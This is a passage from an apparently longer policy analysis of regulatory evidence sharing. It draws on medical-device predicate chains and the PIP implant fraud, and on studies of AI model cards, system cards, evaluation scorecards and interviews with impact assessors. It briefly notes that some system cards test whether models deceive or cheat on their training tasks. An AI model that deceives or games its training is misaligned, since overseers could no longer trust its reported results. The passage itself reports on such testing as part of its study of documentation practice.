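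Small differences can also accumulate. In a hypothetical example, the first triage tool catches 90% of emergencies, and a reviewer can't distinguish a fall of one percentage point from chance. If each new version is one point worse than the last, the tenth successor catches 80%, although every comparison with the previous version looked acceptable. Comparing each version with the original would reveal the decline. AI evaluations that report only whether a new model is about as safe as the previous one carry a similar risk.

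Surgical mesh shows how far the chains can extend. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced the predicates of 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015, and found 771 connections among 477 meshes. Some chains could not be traced further because the public documents did not identify the predicate. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* adds that companies had not made public the scientific evidence for equivalence, although the law required it.

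*Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) examined 28,556 devices from 2008 to 2017. Devices that went through premarket approval, a stricter procedure that requires clinical trials, were 2.7 times as likely to be recalled at any given time as devices that entered by similarity, and 7.3 times as likely to face a high-risk recall. Devices that entered by similarity still made up 97% of those recalled, because almost all devices entered that way (about 99%, by a rough calculation from these figures).

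Recall rates can't show whether premarket approval or clearance by similarity is better at finding faults, because the devices in the two groups differ too much. Premarket approval is for high-risk products, where a small defect can kill and manufacturers watch closely for trouble. A higher recall rate among these products would not show that clinical trials make devices more dangerous. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices Cleared Through the FDA 510(k) Pathway* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) avoids mixing the two groups by covering only devices cleared by similarity. Of the 3,194 plastic surgery devices studied, 197 (6.2%) had recalls, including 11 with recalls in the most serious class. That is a useful base rate, but it can't show what a different procedure would have caught.

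Research on predicates gives more direct evidence about inherited faults. In the scoping review, 4.3% of cleared devices relied on a predicate with a recall in progress, and devices whose predicates had been recalled were more likely to be recalled themselves. We would expect this if faults pass from one device to the next. Some of the association could have other causes, because a company often uses its own earlier product as the predicate, and a careless company may produce two bad devices independently. Either way, a regulator could reduce the risk with little effort by reopening later clearances whenever it recalls a predicate. AI regulators that reuse an evaluation would similarly need to record which decisions relied on it, so that they could find those decisions if they later discovered that the test was faulty.

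### The PIP breast implants

The best-known failure of a shared device certificate involved both an audit and a dossier. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of silicone breast implants, hired TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, to assess its implants under EU law. A certificate from one notified body let PIP put the CE mark on the implants and sell them throughout the European Economic Area. Some other countries also accepted the mark or gave it weight in their own decisions.

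PIP's dossier named an approved medical-grade gel. For years the company filled most of its implants with a cheaper gel made from industrial silicone that no authority had approved for the purpose. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and checked the quality system. The EU's Court of Justice later considered a German patient's claim and recorded that TÜV Rheinland never examined PIP's business records or had any implants tested in those years. The patient argued that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the missing purchases of approved gel.

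French inspectors discovered the substitution in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then, between 300,000 and 400,000 women in about 65 countries had the implants. A French court convicted the company's founder of fraud in 2013.

In 2017 the Court of Justice ruled that EU law at the time did not give notified bodies a general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. They did have to act if they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. Courts in France and Germany have since disagreed about TÜV Rheinland's liability, but under the ruling an assessor could complete every routine step without looking at what was inside the product.

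This case shows that such a failure can happen, but not how often. It also doesn't prove that separate approvals would have worked better. If 30 countries had each read the same dossier and announced their visits, PIP might have deceived them all. But the certificate did spread the harm, because most of those countries had no check of their own that could have caught the fraud before sale.

One piece of evidence suggests that a second look might have helped. The FDA inspected PIP's factory in 2000, when the company wanted to sell salt-water implants in the United States, and sent a warning letter listing at least 11 departures from good manufacturing practice. The inspection concerned a different product and did not uncover the gel, but it showed that an inspector with no commercial tie to PIP could find serious problems at a factory whose quality system a notified body had approved.

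EU law now requires notified bodies to visit manufacturers of higher-risk devices without notice at least once every five years. They must also test a sample of devices, or samples from production, to check that the product matches its dossier. The nearest AI equivalent to the PIP fraud would be filing test results for one model and selling another. Swapping a model is easier than swapping silicone, and it can happen without intent to deceive if a supplier updates the model behind a triage tool. To catch a swap, an assessor would need to test the version hospitals are using, on a date the company didn't choose.

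## Current AI practice: studies of model cards and interviews with assessors

AI regulators have no equivalent of the device regulators' joint audit. The most common AI document with several kinds of reader is the model card, which a developer publishes to describe a model and usually report some test results. Some researchers have studied what these cards contain, and others have interviewed people who write impact assessments. Most of the card studies check whether a card mentions a topic, which is close to measuring compliance with a format. The interviews are better evidence of how companies turn one assessment into another.

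### How model cards gained readers

Mitchell and colleagues, then at Google, proposed the model card in 2019, with set sections such as intended use and ethical considerations. They later moved to Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and the site then made the card part of each model's page. Large laboratories also publish system cards, which cover the product built around a model and are usually much longer.

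Many readers of a model card are developers deciding whether to build on the model, but hospital buyers, researchers and regulators now read it too. Under California's SB 53, it can also be the official report. Unlike the device regulators, these readers have never agreed on what each of them needs from the card.

In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) compiled 43 items that ethics guidelines and documentation schemes ask developers to explain, then looked for them in ten model cards. All ten described the quality of the training or test data. Six gave some assessment of the risks of using the model, but only one described measures to make it safer or more robust, and none explained how the developer protected the privacy of people in the data. Five of the ten came from a list of cards that earlier studies had praised, so a random sample would probably have done worse.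 Puhlfürß and colleagues suggest that the original 2019 template is partly to blame, because it put ethical considerations at the end and left them vague.

### What the cards contain

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models (ones anyone can download and run) on Hugging Face in January 2026 for *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*. Of these, 498 (99.6%) had a model card and 376 (75.2%) had safety-specific fields.

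The second figure is a poor measure of testing. Chae and colleagues searched the cards for words connected with NIST's categories of AI risk and counted a card under a category if it contained a single mention. Information security came up in 288 cards, chemical, biological or nuclear dangers in 256, and harmful bias in only 183. When they read the safety sections, they often found general disclaimers, such as a warning that the model "may generate harmful content". These disclaimers did not describe a test method, any observed failures or the conditions under which the safeguards break down.

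A company building a triage tool can't do much with such a general warning. No reader will object to it, because it is true of nearly every language model. The company could use a specific result, such as the finding about frequent emergency visitors, because it could repeat the test on its own tool.

A model's developer predicted the content of its card much better than its number of downloads did. Chae and colleagues compared the cards' wording by computer and found that cards from the same large developer were similar, though those from many other developers varied widely. Meta's and Google's cards had more safety-related words than those for Alibaba's Qwen models. Downloads accounted for less than 1% of the variation in the number of such words (R² < 0.01).

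The result suggests that developers mainly follow their own house style. If readers' needs shaped the cards, one might expect the most popular models to have the fullest cards, since they presumably have the most readers with legal duties. However, all 500 models were popular, and a sample that included obscure models might have shown a stronger link. Word counts also don't distinguish a long disclaimer from a long list of results.

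Some of the information missing from the cards exists elsewhere. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample, and their cards list a permissive licence that places no limits on what the model is used for. Alibaba has also published a policy restricting some uses, but the cards don't mention it. A hospital's lawyer who read only the card would conclude that every lawful use was allowed.

Cards also rarely disclose whether a developer trained the model on another model's output, which can make the two models' errors less independent. The triage company might want a second model to check the first one's decisions, but it usually couldn't tell from the cards whether the second had learned from the first.

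Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, sorted 100 Hugging Face model cards by whether they covered a topic in detail, mentioned it or left it out. More than 90% covered the model's design, its computing needs and the measures used to evaluate it. About 65% addressed safety evaluation and about 60% addressed bias, often superficially. Only about 20% addressed interpretability, which concerns how a model reaches its answers.

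The cards also used 947 different section names, including 97 for information about usage. Inconsistent headings make it harder to notice that something is missing. An official who finds no section called "out-of-scope uses" has to read the whole card before concluding that the developer set no limits. This inconsistency therefore makes inattentive reading, and the gaps it allows, more likely.

### A question that few developers answer in public

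Child safety is a useful test because it is vital to some readers of a model card and irrelevant to many others. In *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) searched the public documents of 14 widely used image and video generators for any evaluation concerning children, sexual content in general, or child sexual abuse material.

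| Generators | Public card | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Sora, Sora 2 | Yes | All three topics |
| DALL-E 3 | Yes | Sexual content in general |
| Imagen 4, Veo 3.1, FLUX.1, DeepSeek Janus, SDXL, Z-Image | Yes | None of the three |
| Runway Gen 4.5, Grok Imagine, Midjourney, Pika, Luma | No | – |

Nine of the 14 models (64%) had a model card, but only two (14%), both OpenAI Sora models, had a card with a section on child safety. Counting cards would therefore overstate how often a child-protection agency could find the information it wanted.

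The gap has causes other than generic writing. In the United States it is illegal to generate this material even for a test, so developers either test harmless stand-ins or don't test at all. A detailed public account of safeguards can also help offenders pick the weakest model. Kale and colleagues stress that a developer may have safeguards it hasn't described, so a blank in a public card doesn't always mean that the work wasn't done. Some results probably shouldn't be public, which is an argument for giving certain authorities a separate, confidential part of the file.

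### A perfect score and two readers

The large laboratories' documents are much fuller than the typical model card. Mamirov and colleagues reviewed five from 2025. OpenAI's for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety evaluations, including attacks on the model by several outside organisations, biological and cybersecurity tests, and checks for deception. Anthropic's for Claude 4.5 covered the risks of models that act as agents in the most depth, and included studies of whether the model cheats on its training tasks. Google's for Gemini 3 and Meta's for Llama 4 covered environmental effects, and xAI's for Grok 4.1 focused on which requests the model refuses and how well it resists attack. These differences again seem to reflect each company's own reporting style.

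Mamirov and colleagues then scored the public documents for 50 models on a 100-point scale. For each topic, a program searched the web and three language models voted on whether the coverage was detailed, superficial or absent. Several leading laboratories scored about 80%, and most other developers scored below 60%.

The leading laboratories probably answer to more regimes than anyone else, and their documents were the most complete. This is some evidence against the idea that documents become less complete as they serve more readers. But like the large recipients of American federal grants, these laboratories also have far more money and staff, and the comparison can't separate the effect of those resources from the effect of answering to more regimes.

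Developers lost the most points on safety. Each topic was worth four points per model, or 200 across the 50 models. Developers lost 148 points (74%) on deception, 124 (62%) on hallucination, or inventing facts, and 116 (58%) on child safety.

A high score doesn't make a document fit for a particular use. For example, a laboratory could earn all 100 points for a document that two people read for different purposes. One is an official who applies the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, with its four severe hazards, and the other works for the triage company and needs evidence for the AI Act's high-risk duties.

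| Topic in the scorecard | The official | The triage company |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Answers the question | Answers the question |
| Weapons and cyber risks | Answers the question | Not needed |
| Harmful manipulation | Answers the question | Little use |
| Deception | Part of the answer on loss of control | Too general |
| Hallucination | Little use | Too general: it concerns test questions, not patients' notes |
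| Fairness and bias | Not one of the four hazards | Too general: it concerns stereotypes in test questions, not urgency levels |
| Uses the developer rules out | Some use | Answers the question, if medical use is among them |
| Missed emergencies, and whether nurses catch them | Not needed | Missing |

The official would learn a lot, though even a perfect score doesn't require a section specifically on loss of human control. The triage company would get the version number, any ban on medical use and several results too general to rely on. More detail on the same topics wouldn't help the company, because it needs tests of its own finished tool.

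The scorecard's weights also favour some readers. Fairness is worth three points and energy use one, so a laboratory could score 97 without publishing anything on fairness, or 99 without reporting its energy use, the main figure a sustainability reader would look for. Mamirov and colleagues deliberately gave more weight to severe risks, and any single score for several audiences requires a similar choice. The score also measures what a developer wrote, not the quality of the tests.

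### Why thin cards don't show the effect of sharing

These studies show that many documents with several kinds of reader are generic, but they do not prove that having several kinds of reader makes them so. Many of the developers on Hugging Face are researchers or hobbyists who wrote a card for other developers, not to satisfy a regulator. Their cards might have been just as thin with a single reader. None of the studies compares a shared document with separate ones, or a developer's cards from before and after a regulator began to use them.

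California may provide such a comparison. Researchers could compare model cards from before and after SB 53 took effect, both for developers the law covers and for those it doesn't. The law is about catastrophic risk, so if official use draws effort towards the official questions, the covered developers' sections on weapons and cyberattacks should have improved while their sections on fairness and energy became shorter or vaguer. The other developers' cards should show no similar change. SB 53 covers few developers, and their models change quickly, so researchers could detect only a large effect.

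### How assessors reuse their own work

People who write assessments can describe reuse directly. Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra (2026) interviewed 26 privacy professionals from 17 countries, mostly in Europe, in early 2025 for *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments*. Twenty-four discussed how AI rules would affect their work. They were used to writing data protection impact assessments, and the AI Act was about to also require fundamental rights assessments for some of the same systems.

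Several interviewees already treated an existing assessment as the baseline for the next one. A researcher in Belgium said that teams could build a rights assessment on an earlier data protection assessment. A privacy lawyer in Italy said that widening the data protection assessment to cover rights would "save money and time", but warned against assuming that the two are identical. The amended AI Act now similarly lets hospitals copy the relevant parts of the data protection assessment into the rights assessment.

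The quality of the copy depends on the quality of the baseline, which the interviews give reasons to worry about. Twelve of the 26 interviewees had no explicit criteria for deciding whether a data protection assessment was good enough, and nine judged it by completeness. A privacy engineer in the United States said it was very hard to know whether the answers were accurate without testing them. Six interviewees said nobody reviews assessments after completion. Of the 21 who discussed involving the people whose data was at stake, 11 said this rarely or never happened.

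Suppose a hospital wrote its data protection assessment for the triage tool two years ago without talking to patients, and nobody has opened it since. If the hospital now bases a rights assessment on it, the new document may have every required heading and still contain nothing from the patients who wait longer when the tool is wrong. Starting afresh wouldn't guarantee that anyone consulted them, but someone would at least have to consider again whether to do so.

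The professionals also described assessments that one supplier writes for all its customers. Very large suppliers offer these, and customers save a lot of time by drawing on them. A data protection specialist in Turkey had received some that were comprehensive and others too thin to accept. A consultant in the United States said that suppliers often keep their assessments vague on purpose, so that it is hard to hold them to anything. This is one person's opinion, but the card studies can't detect such a motive. A supplier that makes a specific statement to many customers gives each of them something to enforce, so it has more to lose by being precise.

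Sharing can also give customers more bargaining power. A privacy adviser in the Netherlands writes "umbrella" assessments of cloud providers, which cover the risks common to many customer organisations before any one of them has to answer to the regulator. The adviser also described using institutions' bargaining power to win audit rights, so that independent auditors could check, for example, whether the provider was deleting data on time. A single small hospital would be unlikely to get those rights from a large cloud company. Unlike the vague supplier documents, umbrella assessments are commissioned by the customers' side, much as investors rather than borrowers paid Egan-Jones for its ratings.

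### Fatigue, and a dissenting view

The phrase "assessment fatigue" comes from a security and data protection expert in Germany, who called rights assessments "just one more thing to do". Others complained about paperwork, overlapping laws and the resources that multiple assessments take. If they are right, the separate assessments that a shared one replaces may be copies of one another written by tired assessors, and combining them would lose little.

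A data protection specialist in Sweden with about 29 years' experience took the opposite view. This person welcomed additional assessments because people who work in IT "are extremely reluctant to do [the] right things", and more requirements protect the people who use their products. On this view, repeated assessments are useful because each one gives someone another chance to insist on a change. The argument for a second look is similar, but here the benefit comes from pressure on the company and would exist even if the second assessor found nothing new.

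Wairimu and colleagues also asked about a single assessment covering privacy, security, human rights and other matters. Of the 23 who discussed it, eight mentioned benefits and 13 difficulties. Some of the benefits went beyond saving time. A consultant in the Netherlands said that a combined assessment can reveal how one risk makes another worse. In the triage tool, for example, keeping psychiatric histories out of the test data protects privacy but also stops the company from finding out whether the tool penalises patients who have one. Two teams writing separate reports might each approve their own part without noticing this conflict.

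One British adviser expected a combined document to run to perhaps 100 pages, and another thought it could become too high-level to be useful to anyone responsible for a particular area. The Dutch adviser who writes umbrella assessments warned that folding a data protection assessment into a general business review tends to reduce it to one or two indicators. An auditor in Poland had made a small version of a common core with annexes work, covering EU data protection law and the financial sector's digital resilience rules in one process. The auditor did the overlapping parts together but judged the consequences separately.

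The researchers found participants through their own networks and referrals, and relied on what people said about their work without examining the finished documents. Only five participants said they had carried out a rights assessment, so most views about combining the two were predictions. The interviews make it plausible that reuse passes on old weaknesses, but they can't show how often this happens.

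### Companies' complaints about duplication

*“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) draws on 15 interviews with companies and civil society groups, and a workshop with 15 participants. Its evidence comes mainly from those who have to comply with the rules. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned the study. The German AI Association supported it and, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *How the AI Act can be simplified without losing its protective effect*, opened its network for the interviews. This may have brought in more companies with complaints about the rules than a random sample would have.

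Companies said that overlapping laws troubled them more than the AI Act alone. The software company SAP expected to report the same incident under several laws. Jungheinrich, which makes forklift trucks, described 20 or 50 required documents that staff must write and keep up to date. This burden could lower quality, because a company with 50 documents is likely to let some go out of date, and a regulator may then rely on an outdated description of the product.

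The bank N26 put the overlap between the AI Act's conformity assessment and German rules on banks' risk management at "more or less 90%". Even if this estimate is right, reuse could still be unsafe, because the remaining tenth could be the part that matters most. Doreen Soeder, head of compliance at the German company Tiplu, said that the only "really new" element in the AI Act was human oversight. For a triage tool, that means checking whether a busy nurse notices a wrong severity level. A company that resubmitted its existing file would leave out this check.

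Hacker and colleagues recommend moving most of the AI requirements for products such as medical devices into the products' own laws. They argue that the extra layer of AI rules adds complexity without demonstrable safety benefits. Their interviews can't establish that the safety benefits are missing, because they recorded opinions about burdens and didn't compare the faults found under one set of rules with those found under two. The main duties for high-risk systems also hadn't begun to apply.

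Civil society groups were suspicious of the exercise. Jürgen Bering of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil rights organisation, said that "simplification" was often a cover for dismantling protections. Others objected that the public sees little of the documentation companies complain about. Maria Zerhusen of the recruitment firm Empion said that companies trying to comply were at a disadvantage because others ignored the rules and no authority enforced them. Her remark supports the theory that effort depends on whether anyone is checking.

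### Standard forms for sharing results

Two recent proposals with similar names would share test results in a standard form. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviews 68 papers on the reporting of AI evaluations and proposes a short form. The form lists the languages and types of input that the developer tested, then gives each result with its test, its measure and how the testers prompted the model. It has separate spaces for safety results and for risk assessments by outsiders. For models with systemic risk, the developer would add the evaluations and adversarial tests that the AI Act requires.

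They filled in the form for existing models, and the blanks are revealing. The example for OLMo 2, an open model, has nine capability results but a single safety figure, 80.6, with no measure to explain what it counts. The space for outside risk assessments is empty. The example for Qwen3-4B-Base lists 63 languages and 11 capability tests, but nothing at all under safety. (It is a base model, which developers normally train further before giving it to the public, so the gap is less alarming than it would be in a finished product.)

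Missing safety results are easier to notice on the form, where they leave an empty row, than in an ordinary model card. The device regulators' rule on omissions has a similar benefit, but those regulators can refuse a report, whereas a developer who leaves a row blank on this form faces no consequence. Dhar and colleagues also want the form to be easy to write and not to require expensive tests, so the form alone wouldn't lead to more testing.

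*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a live system that gathers published results automatically. It covers 5,816 models, 635 standard tests and about 102,000 results. Readers can trace each score to the exact test, subset and measure behind it. For example, GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH" comes from a version called MATH-500, so comparing it with another model's score on the full test would be misleading.

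For each result, the system records whether the settings needed to repeat it are available, how complete the documentation is, who reported it, and whether it can be compared with other results. Each reader has to judge whether the evidence is enough, because the system doesn't pass or fail the model. This is close to Christoph's proposal that regulators share evidence and decide separately.

The first results from the system suggest how little there is to share at present:

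- 96.5% of results lack at least one of the basic settings that someone would need to repeat them.
- Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, the outsiders had filled in 16.6% of these settings and the developers none.
- For 98.2% of combinations of model and test, only one party has published a result.
- Where several organisations did report the same measure, their figures differed by more than the system's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

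Second results are so rarely published that regulators who agreed to share one result would usually have no second one to lose. When a second result does exist, it differs noticeably from the first about half the time. Some of these differences must come from different settings rather than mistakes, but readers often can't tell which because the settings are missing. A regulator that relied on the only available result would have no warning that another tester might get a different one.

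Reuel and colleagues also offer separate views of the same data for researchers and for policy readers. This should save both groups time, because the 12 people interviewed during the system's development differed in which details they needed before they could use a result. Separate views take less work than a common core with annexes, but they provide less information, because an annex contains extra tests for a particular regime. For example, if nobody has tested a model on otherwise identical male and female patients, that result is missing from both views.
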